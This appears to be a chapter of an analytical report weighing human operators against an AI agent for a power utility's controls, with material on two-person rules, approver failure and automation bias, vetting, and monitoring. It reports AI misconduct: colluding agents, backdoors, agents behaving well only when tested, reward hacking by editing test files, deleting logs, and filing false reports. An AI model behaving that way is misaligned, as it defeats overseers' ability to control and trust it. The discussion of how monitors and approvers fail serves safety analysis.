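A two-person rule matters more to the utility than majority voting. Either party can refuse, so a harmful action goes ahead only if both get it wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so if any model could veto an action, very few mistakes would get past all of them. However, each extra veto also blocks some correct actions, and a control room that can't agree to disconnect a district in an emergency may lose the whole grid.

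A weaker model might make a better second approver than a strong one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but they would have missed a little under half of the leading models' errors, while another leading model would have missed about 60%. The small models would also have objected to about a third of the correct answers, so the utility would get more false alarms along with the extra protection.

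These figures all measure honest errors on questions with known answers. The 60% figure may be too low for a compromised model. If someone had planted a backdoor in the model and both copies read the text that triggers it, the second copy might approve everything the first proposed. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that joined one another's attack in July 2026 are better evidence about deliberate collusion than any test of general knowledge.

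The managers can't prove that two approvers fail independently by waiting to see whether they fail together. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the risk at about 1/300 of its true level.

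The utility can test an approver without waiting for real harmful proposals by planting some and counting how many get through. Of 20 planted proposals, an approver with a 5% miss rate would let through one on average, and one with a 60% miss rate would let through twelve, so a day of such drills could distinguish the two. An approver's miss rate is therefore far easier to measure than the agent's rate of misbehavior, as long as the planted proposals resemble what a misbehaving agent would propose.

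### What the formula leaves out

The formula produces an average, so it can give the same result for two arrangements even when one risks a much larger loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $500 million and a 1 in 20 chance of losing $10 million both come to $500,000 a year, but only the larger loss might bankrupt the utility.

Suppose 100 utilities each expect an average of 0.0003 wrongful blackouts a year, whether human operators or an AI model control the power. If the operators act independently, one city loses power about every 33 years, and its neighbors can help. If all 100 utilities use the same model and a single flaw causes every failure, 100 cities lose power together about every 3,300 years. The expected number of blackouts is the same, but the simultaneous ones would do far more damage because nobody would have spare power or repair crews to lend. A utility that calculates only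 its own losses will miss this difference, so a regulator needs to assess it.

An agent's speed makes *L* harder to estimate. An operator who wanted to disconnect every district would need time, during which a colleague might step in, whereas an agent could send all the commands before anyone noticed. The managers should therefore base *L* on how much damage an agent could do before someone stopped it, not on how much one operator has done in the past.

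How long it takes to detect a problem depends on the kind of harm. People notice a blackout at once, but they might not notice an agent that ran transformers slightly too hot or passed maps of the grid to an outsider. If an agent makes 20,000 decisions a year, a fault that goes unnoticed for a month would affect more than 1,600 of them. Human insiders can also stay hidden for a long time, as Ana Montes did, so the risk of slow detection doesn't always favor people. If someone reads an agent's complete logs, the agent might even be easier to catch.

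Because of deterrence, the inputs aren't independent. An operator who knows that a colleague must agree may never try anything, so the two-person rule probably lowers the attempt rate, *a*, as well as *g*. If the utility abolished the rule and kept the operators, it should raise *a* as well as changing *g* to 1. There is less reason to expect the same effect on an AI agent. Outsiders who attack the agent also adapt to its defenses. They may try another channel if the utility blocks one, and they are likely to repeat an attack that works.

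The formula also treats all losses as money, even though lost lives, unlike lost power, can't be restored. The utility could assign deaths a very high cost, or it could set a separate limit on the chance of a fatal blackout that applies regardless of savings elsewhere. Replacing the operators is also hard to reverse. If the agent performed poorly after two years, the managers could switch it off in a minute, but they couldn't rehire and retrain 60 people in time for the next storm.

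Finally, the table counts only wrongful disconnections. An agent that never disconnected anyone would score perfectly, even though it might let the whole grid collapse in an emergency. A full comparison needs another row for each side, covering failures to disconnect when it was necessary, and the agent's speed would be an advantage there.

### Which input decides the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

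| Change | Operators' yearly harm | Agent's yearly harm | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $450,000 | $420,000 | Agent |
| Each operator has a 1 in a million chance per year of attempting sabotage | $301,500 | $420,000 | Operators |
| Operators make a dangerous error in 1 in 10,000 decisions | $2.25 million | $420,000 | Agent |
| An outside attack on the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of steering it | $450,000 | $172,500 | Agent |
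| The agent is misaligned in 1 in a million decisions | $450,000 | $770,000 | Operators |
| The agent is misaligned in 1 in 10,000 decisions | $450,000 | $50.3 million | Operators |
| The agent's approver is a copy that misses 60% | $450,000 | $5.04 million | Operators |

The totals start so close together that almost any change can reverse the ranking, so how far each input could plausibly move them matters more. The operators' sabotage rate is uncertain by a factor of 100, yet moving it from one end of its range to the other changes their total by only a third. Their honest errors could have a larger effect, but the utility can count those in its own logs.

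The agent's compromise row is less certain, partly because it leaves out developer-side insiders. At the operators' rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the nine people who could each change the agent alone would add $22,500, not quite enough to reverse the ranking. If all 150 of the developer's staff with access to training or weights could also act alone, they would add another $375,000, and the agent would be clearly worse. It is therefore worth asking the developer about the "unknown" in the managers' list.

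The ranking depends on the agent's rate of misalignment. The break-even rate is about 3.6 in 10 million decisions, and nobody has evidence that reliably shows whether a real agent is above or below it. After 20,000 representative trials with no misalignment, the managers could rule out rates above 1.5 in 10,000, but the agent's expected harm could still be anywhere between $270,000 and about $75 million a year.

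The managers can't do much to narrow that range quickly, but they can choose which checks the agent's actions must pass before reaching the switches. If misalignment were at the highest rate consistent with those 20,000 trials, the checks could miss only about 3 in 10,000 of the agent's harmful actions for its risk to match the operators'. A single human approver who misses 5% would miss far too many.

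## Dividing authority between people and AI systems

Besides relying on 60 operators or on an agent that acts alone, the utility could divide authority between them. The agent could advise the operators, need their approval, or have the power to stop them. The managers calculated that removing the agent's human approver would raise its expected harm twentyfold, so the division of authority could matter as much as the choice of model.

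### Five ways to share the controls

The table shows whether one bad operator, one misaligned model or one developer-side insider could cause a wrongful blackout without a knowing accomplice.

| Arrangement | One bad operator | One misaligned model | One developer-side insider | Cost in speed | Wrongly blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, two operators decide | No | Only by misleading both operators | Only by making the AI mislead both | As slow as today | As many as today |
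| AI proposes, a person approves | Only by tricking the AI into proposing it | Yes, if the approver misses it | Yes, if the approver misses it | Every action waits for the approver | The approver's mistaken refusals |
| A person proposes, the AI can block | Only if the AI misses it | No, but it can block a necessary disconnection | No, but the insider can make the AI block one | A few seconds on top of one operator's decision | The AI's false alarms |
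| AI acts alone within fixed limits | Only by tricking the AI or changing the limits | Yes, up to the limits | Yes, up to the limits | None within the limits | Anything necessary beyond the limits, until a person steps in |
| AI acts alone | Only by tricking the AI | Yes | Yes | None | The AI's own mistaken refusals |

An insider at the AI's developer can do at least as much damage as a misaligned model, because they can make the model misaligned. Limiting the AI to an advisory role protects less than it seems to if the operators have no other source of information. Two people who read the same false AI summary of the sensor data can easily agree on a mistake.

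If the AI can only block disconnections that an operator proposes, neither can cut the power alone. To keep the AI from blocking a necessary disconnection, the utility could let a second operator overrule its refusals. Suppose the AI and the second operator each miss 5% of harmful proposals and wrongly refuse 2% of necessary ones, and their mistakes are independent. Adding the second operator would reduce the share of necessary disconnections that are blocked from 2% to 0.04%. However, it would also raise the share of harmful proposals that get through from 5% to nearly 10%, because a saboteur would have two chances to get approval.

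Power grids already let simple machines act alone within fixed limits. In August 2019, two large British generators dropped out after a lightning strike, and relays disconnected about a million customers without an operator's approval when the grid's frequency fell too low. Such relays react in a fraction of a second, which weakens the argument that an AI agent must act alone to be fast enough. The agent could still add judgment, for instance by considering which districts contain hospitals, but it could do much of this in advance by drafting a plan for people to approve.

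Limiting an AI agent's permissions caps the damage from misuse but doesn't prevent it. *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026) discusses Microsoft's example of an expense agent that can approve routine reimbursements but lacks the other permissions of the employee it works for. Someone could still talk the agent into paying a false claim, but the agent couldn't change the payroll. Brown also asks whether the limits are set somewhere the model can't edit them. A utility would need to limit total disconnections per hour or per day as well as the number per command, because an agent that may disconnect 5,000 homes at a time can black out 500,000 with 100 commands.

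A common proposal is to let agents do routine work and reserve irreversible actions for people. In Alger (2026), *Could AI Agents Be the Next Insider Threat?*, Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, recommends this and says approval should require a trusted device and a fingerprint. His company sells identity checks, but his advice makes sense because an approval is worthless if a compromised agent can click "approve" itself or get another agent to do so. A fingerprint shows that a person approved the action, but that person may not have understood it.

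### The two-person rule

The US military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons during the Cold War to keep a single disturbed or disloyal person from setting one off. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or certain critical parts. Both people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another center normally also has to agree to the launch.

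The military's version of the two-person rule requires the second person to be able to judge what they approve. An operator who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one would not satisfy it by approving an AI agent's proposals.

The rule also covers only the people who carry out an order. The president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent, so the rule doesn't protect against a reckless president. The control room has the same gap if both operators obey any order that appears to come from the national grid.

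Adding a third person, or a tenth, may not improve safety. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to calls for more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, who co-wrote the guide to worst practices, then argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make a facility less secure.

One reason is that any guard could be an insider. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a saboteur, a site with 10 guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 100 guards has nearly a 10% chance. Guards may also leave the work to each other, which Sagan calls social shirking. Finally, managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks that cancel out the extra protection.

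Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that an argument is coherent, but not how real guards behave. Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggests further ways in which new guards could backfire, such as by making existing ones feel less valued, and cites interview evidence of this at some US plants. But Bunn points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that adding guards brings no benefit.

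Giving another person authority over an action makes sabotage harder if everyone must approve the action, but easier if any one of them can take it alone. If operators can already disconnect the city, letting an AI agent do so without their agreement makes sabotage easier. Even when both the AI and an operator must approve, people may shirk. The operator may stop checking proposals that the AI is supposed to have checked, while the engineers who tune the AI may rely on the operator to catch its mistakes.

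### Germanwings 9525 and the locked door

Airlines have spent decades dividing authority between two pilots and a growing amount of automation, and two kinds of disaster show what can go wrong with the pilots and with the automation.

On March 24, 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the copilot of Germanwings flight 9525, waited until the captain left the cockpit, then locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to break in, but about ten minutes later the plane hit a mountain in southern France, killing all 150 people on board. Lubitz had rehearsed the altitude setting on the outbound flight that morning.

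Airlines fitted armored cockpit doors after the September 11 hijackings. Crew members outside could open the door with an emergency code if the pilots fell unconscious, but a pilot inside could disable the keypad for several minutes. The designers had to allow this because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code. They assumed the danger would come from outside the cockpit, and Lubitz was able to lock out the captain, the one person who could have stopped him.

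Screening had not removed Lubitz either. He had suffered from severe depression years earlier, and in the weeks before the crash a doctor had recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. None of the doctors he saw warned the aviation authorities or his employer.

A similar case had occurred in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked his copilot out of the cockpit and crashed the plane, killing all 33 people aboard.

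Within days of the Germanwings crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members, including at least one pilot, in the cockpit at all times. US airlines already did so. When one pilot left, a flight attendant came in and could at least open the door again.

In 2016 EASA let airlines decide after assessing the risks, and in 2017 Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the requirement. It argued that swapping people in and out meant opening the cockpit door more often and for longer, which gave attackers a new opportunity. Pilots' unions had also objected that the rule let more people into the cockpit. These objections apply Sagan's argument to a real workplace. The dispute is hard to settle with data because pilots so rarely crash airliners deliberately.

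A flight attendant also fails the military's test for a second person, because few attendants would recognize a dangerous autopilot setting. But an attendant can open the cockpit door without understanding the autopilot. If the utility can't find an approver who understands everything the agent does, it could still benefit from someone with the simpler power to let others back in.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

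One possible response to the locked cockpit door is to give machines more power to overrule people. The US Air Force uses a system that takes control of an F-16 fighter jet when it is about to hit the ground, and credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Something similar might have stopped Lubitz. But the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners show the danger of giving machines that power.

Boeing had added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated it was pointing too steeply upwards. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS soon after takeoff from Jakarta. The captain, whose manual didn't mention MCAS, pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

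A different crew had faced the same fault on the same plane the day before. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, and the crew cut power to the motor that moved the tail and landed safely.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots of this procedure. In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 cut the power as advised, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. The crew had the authority to override MCAS but could not physically complete the procedure.

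MCAS had a limit on how far it could move the tail each time it activated, but it could activate again after the pilots corrected it, so the limit didn't cap the total movement. Boeing had also raised the limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the system, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Boeing employees gave the software more authority, and the crews had no say in it.

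Boeing's redesign compares both sensors and doesn't activate MCAS if they disagree. It also allows only one activation per event and always lets the pilots overpower MCAS. The utility could similarly require an agent to check independent measurements before it acts, cap the agent's total effect, and keep a manual control that works even after the agent has made things worse. It should test that control under bad conditions, because the Ethiopian crew's cutoff switches would have worked well if the plane had been flying slower.

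### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) used simulator experiments, a survey and reviews of earlier research to assess for EASA whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls.

They identified several things a second pilot does that no machine could fully replace. For example, a pilot notices when a colleague becomes ill or confused, even if the signs are subtle. In a 1971 experiment, this took 90 seconds on average. The available sensors were slower or less accurate than a colleague and had trouble detecting partial incapacitation. Detecting incapacitation was especially important because 80% of the crews in one simulator experiment reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several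 pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

A sleeping pilot is a poor backup in a sudden emergency. People can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, but pilots in a simulator found it hard to follow a rule that kept the newly woken pilot out of decisions. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask.

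The researchers also found no technology or procedure that could replace one pilot checking the other's decisions. In one simulated failure, the pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned and they worked through the choice together.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate an equal level of safety, which doesn't prove that the proposal would be less safe. They couldn't assess some of the systems meant to compensate for the missing pilot because manufacturers hadn't given them the details. But EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. EASA also said that flying large airliners with a single pilot for the whole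 flight was "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*.

The utility's plan to replace both operators is more radical than letting one pilot sleep and has far less operating history. If the utility's managers followed EASA's approach, they would list everything the second operator does, including noticing that a colleague seems drunk or frightened, and find another way to do each task before removing anyone.

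### Do people really check what they approve?

Human approval protects the city only if the approver catches harmful proposals. Psychologists doubted that people could be relied on to do this long before AI agents existed, because people tend to rely too much on automated aids, a habit known as automation bias.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events. Students with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events the aid missed, although the gauges showed the problem in both cases. Most students with the aid also followed its recommendations when the gauges contradicted them.

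Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems the aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people follow wrong advice less often but didn't reduce the number of problems they overlooked. These studies used simulated tasks, so the percentages won't be the same in a control room. But they suggest that two operators watching the same AI are a weaker check than two operators watching each other.

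More recently, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't alarming. More worryingly, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

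Adding the testers to the automatic check would have made almost no difference. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, so the two together would have missed 110. The testers would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the automatic check's, so this is another case of correlated failure, this time between people and a machine.

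Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicize these results, because it was replacing the permission requests with its automatic check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and a control-room operator would presumably take more care. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Johann Rehberger's earlier attack showed that someone who studies the automatic check can defeat it far more often than the 11% miss rate suggests.

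Even so, the managers assumed that their approver would miss 5% of harmful actions, but the testers missed 86%. If the utility's approver did as badly, the agent's expected harm in the earlier example would rise from $420,000 to about $7.3 million a year, compared with $8.4 million with no approver.

The approver's job is hard because harmful proposals are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the target objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. In the managers' example, a misaligned agent's approvers would see a harmful proposal only about once every 170 years. Planted test proposals would help keep approvers alert as well as measure their performance. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine.

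How an agent asks for approval might also matter. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole job, although plans differ from single commands in many ways, and a user may reject one simply because of a change of mind. The utility could ask its operators to approve a plan for the coming cold night, and ask again only for departures from it, instead of asking them to approve 55 separate actions a day.

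### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as by recognizing faces in a crowd. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, organizations that use these systems may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match could do serious harm, the requirement does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

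The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due in August 2026, but the EU published an amending law on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems of this kind. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards.

Under the act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two verifiers can work for the same organization, and one can be the person operating the system. That makes compliance easier, but two colleagues looking at the same match on the same screen may well make the same mistake.

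The act also classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, so a European utility's control-room agent would probably need human oversight from December 2027. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override outputs and stop the system safely. But the act does not require two people to approve a disconnection, so its safeguards against a wrongful blackout are less specific than its safeguards for someone a camera misidentifies.

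An organization could try to comply with human oversight requirements by completing a checklist or by measuring whether its overseers catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests between these extremes. Measuring takes more resources, but the Claude Code experiment shows why a checklist could mislead. Most of its testers approved the dangerous command even though they had full authority to refuse it.

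Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in the defense act for fiscal 2025 with a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft of the next defense act would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. By mid-October, the full House had passed its own version of the bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

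The committee's draft leaves out a proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A person could therefore make the final decision using options an AI system selected. The Trump administration goes further in its stated policy, reaffirmed in May 2026, by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for informing the president's decisions as well as carrying them out. All five nuclear powers recognized under the Nonproliferation Treaty have made some commitment to human control. But the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that they have not agreed on definitions or on how to enforce the principle.

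### The power to refuse

Human control of nuclear weapons matters partly because a person can decline to act. On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning center when its computers reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was right, and the satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

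Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted a warning of five missiles, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But he did doubt the automated warning, which people in the automation-bias experiments often failed to do. He was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and a less knowledgeable officer might have passed the warning on.

People can also refuse orders they think are wrong. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Anyone who wants to seize power or commit a large crime usually needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom could cause the plan to fail.

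*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader who controls the systems no longer needs those people's consent. The paper's concerns include AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, systems with hidden loyalties, and a few people gaining sole access to the most powerful systems. The argument is about AI more capable than a control-room agent, but part of it already applies. If a mayor illegally ordered the utility to cut power to a district full of protesters, two operators would have to agree to do it. With an agent in charge, the mayor might need only one cooperative administrator.

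Human refusal is an imperfect safeguard. Organizations often select for obedience, especially nuclear forces. In the 1970s the US Air Force removed Harold Hering, an officer training to launch missiles, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. Operators who are free to refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones out of fear, even while the grid is collapsing.

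One answer to Davidson and colleagues is to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should do this, and Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that could otherwise help with a coup. Such an agent might be better than a person at refusing, because it has no family or career that someone could threaten, and a developer can test its response to thousands of unlawful orders before anyone relies on it.

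Copies of one AI model would refuse orders more uniformly than people would. Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 people, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If 20 copies of one model do the work and respond alike, that chance equals the model's refusal rate. A model that refuses 99% of unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than the 20 people, but one that refuses 10% would be far worse. The people's advantage shrinks if they share fears or beliefs, and one refusal may not stop a leader who can find a replacement.

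The greater weakness is that someone can remove the model's refusals. A leader who wants 20 people to obey has to persuade, threaten or replace them, which takes time and creates witnesses. An insider at the developer might secretly retrain the model or swap in a version without the refusals. The model may also lack the facts it needs. An instruction to disconnect a district looks lawful if it comes with a false report of an overloaded transformer. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that some customers will also object to suppliers deciding what a model should refuse.

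The utility could keep the benefit of human refusal without slowing its response to emergencies by handling disconnections differently depending on what prompts them. The relays, and perhaps the agent, can act within fixed limits when the grid's frequency drops, because independent sensors can confirm the drop. Orders that come from a person while the grid is stable are the ones somebody might need to refuse, and there is usually time to wait for two operators to agree on them.

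## Vetting an AI system, watching it and withdrawing its authority

However the utility divides authority, it must decide whether an AI agent is fit for its role, keep checking that it still is, and be able to withdraw its authority. Organizations already do this with staff, and Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to do it with AI models. They recommend that agencies test a model adversarially under the conditions of its intended job, monitor it continuously while it is in use, and keep strengthening the controls that would prevent harm if a misaligned model got past the tests and the monitoring.

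Those recommendations leave most details unspecified. The table fills in some of them by applying Martin and Mercer's mapping of personnel security to the control room.

| Check on an operator | Nearest equivalent for the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and nationality | The exact model version, who trained it and where | The utility depends on what the developer discloses |
| CV | The developer's description of the model and its test results | The seller writes it |
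| Debts and criminal associates | The training data and the values the developer trained into the model | Outsiders can inspect little of either |
| Criminal record | A record of past incidents | It depends on developers looking for incidents and reporting them |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty, flattery and resistance to manipulation | Researchers disagree about what the results mean |
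| Monitoring at work | Logs of what the agent reads, writes and does | Someone has to read them in time |
| Reports from colleagues | Reports from operators and from the agent itself | Either may stay silent |
| Repeat vetting | A fresh review at every update | The supplier may change the model without notice |

### Before the agent gets access

A model's general test scores are a poor guide to how it would handle a power grid. Martin and Mercer borrow a list of four qualities that make a person trustworthy: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI systems. The utility could test for these by checking whether the agent admits its mistakes, chooses the right districts, and makes the same choice when the same emergency is described in different words. The tests should use the utility's own procedures and awkward situations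 from its logs, such as a night with two failed sensors.

Personality tests are less promising. Martin and Mercer describe the research on AI personality as patchy, but they mention findings that nearly all the mainstream models of early 2025 tended to flatter their users and that models trained to follow instructions tended to be easier to manipulate. A utility should test for both tendencies, because an agent chosen for its obedience might also obey forged orders.

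Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could keep the equivalent of criminal records for AI systems. Such a record could be more informative than a person's because copies of the same model version tend to behave alike. A copy's behavior at another company is therefore evidence about the one in the control room, whereas one engineer's fraud is almost no evidence about another engineer. The public reports on Claude Mythos 5's attacks during testing already serve this purpose for that model. But a voluntary record favors developers that don't look for misbehavior. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, and a company that never searched would appear to have a cleaner record.

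### After the agent gets access

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* argues that because some agents will behave well only under evaluation, the security burden has to shift from testing before deployment to monitoring afterwards. Monitoring covers the agent's real work, but an agent that controls the switches could black out the city in seconds, and a log read the next morning would only help explain what happened. Logs are more useful for catching slow harm and early signs of trouble, such as small inaccuracies in the agent's reports or repeated requests for more access.

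The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, describes two hypothetical cases that show how logs can fail. In one, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the records look legitimate. In the other, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence in them. The utility should therefore store logs where the agent can't edit them, record who gave each instruction, and review the agent's permissions regularly.

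An update calls for a much bigger review than a promotion does, because a promoted employee is still the same person, while an updated model may have little in common with its predecessor. Mythos 5's successors committed severely harmful acts much less often in Anthropic's simulation, but another update could just as easily make an agent worse. Martin and Mercer warn that new risks may develop if an upgrade gets less scrutiny than the original system did.

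The utility should therefore treat each new version as a new hire. It would repeat all the tests for the role, compare the results with the old version's on the same cases, and limit the new version to giving advice for a while. If this took six weeks and the supplier released an update every two months, the utility would be reviewing new versions most of the time. Skipping most updates would be better, but the utility would need a contract that lets it stay on a version it has tested.

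### Giving agents a way to report problems

Personnel security relies on people raising concerns, but none of OpenAI's agents told a human about the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents behave better when they have an official way to report a problem.

The idea comes from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology focused on changing the circumstances in which people offend. In a 2025 study, Gomez gave ten models a reporting channel in the blackmail scenario, and the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%.

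In the 2026 experiment, eight models from five developers each attempted nine programming problems five times. Every problem had a faulty automatic checker, which might reject a correct solution. A model could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by editing the test files. In some runs it had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, a written policy against cheating, or both.

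| What the agent had | Runs with cheating (out of 360) |
|---|---|
| No reporting tool or policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. All 19 remaining cases of cheating came from two Google models. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with the tool alone or the policy alone than with neither, so a utility would need to test this measure on its own agent.

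The reports were also accurate, with 153 of 154 identifying the actual fault. Where the tool was available, monitoring the agents' visible reasoning and code comments revealed the fault in 38% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48%. In the remaining 52%, neither source revealed it. Agents often noticed something wrong but left it out of their final answers. Across the whole experiment, they raised a concern in their reasoning or comments in 44% of runs, but in their final answers in only 12%.

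Gomez screened 14 models and kept the eight that cheated often enough to study, so 23.6% isn't a typical rate. The prompts that offered the tool also told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so it's hard to separate the tool's effect from the advice's. Six models didn't cheat in 45 runs each, but by the 3/*n* rule their true rates could still be nearly 7%, or higher if repeated attempts at the same problem aren't independent.

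Even so, a reporting channel takes little effort to provide, and it addresses the situation behind several of the worst incidents of 2026, in which an agent had no permitted way to finish its task. The control-room agent should be able to report that it has no acceptable option and reach a person who can answer within minutes. Gomez cites research in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, so the utility should treat an agent's report about another agent only as a reason to investigate.

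### Where the comparison with staff breaks down

Some checks work better on an AI system than on a person. The utility can run the agent through thousands of simulated emergencies and replay one with a single detail changed to see how that detail affects the agent's behavior. Researchers can partly inspect what happens inside a model. Privacy is also less of an obstacle, because the utility can read everything its agent writes. In the Germanwings case, the copilot's doctors did not warn his employer.

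Fairness also matters less with an agent. Suspending one by mistake doesn't ruin anyone's career, as acting on an innocent employee's failed polygraph could. If operators can take over, the utility can suspend the agent on much weaker evidence than it would need against a person.

But the prospect of dismissal or prison can't deter an agent with no career to lose. The agent may also recognize a test and behave better during it, as the five countries' agencies acknowledge in their guidance. And because the agent's copies share its faults, the utility can't replace a suspended agent with another copy, the way it would replace a suspended operator with a colleague. The utility has to suspend every copy at once, so it needs a different kind of substitute.

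### Who should judge the agent

The developer knows most about the model but also profits from selling it. The utility would suffer the consequences of a bad decision, but it can't see how the model was trained or what went wrong at the developer. An outside assessor could help if it had enough access and the developer couldn't control its conclusions.

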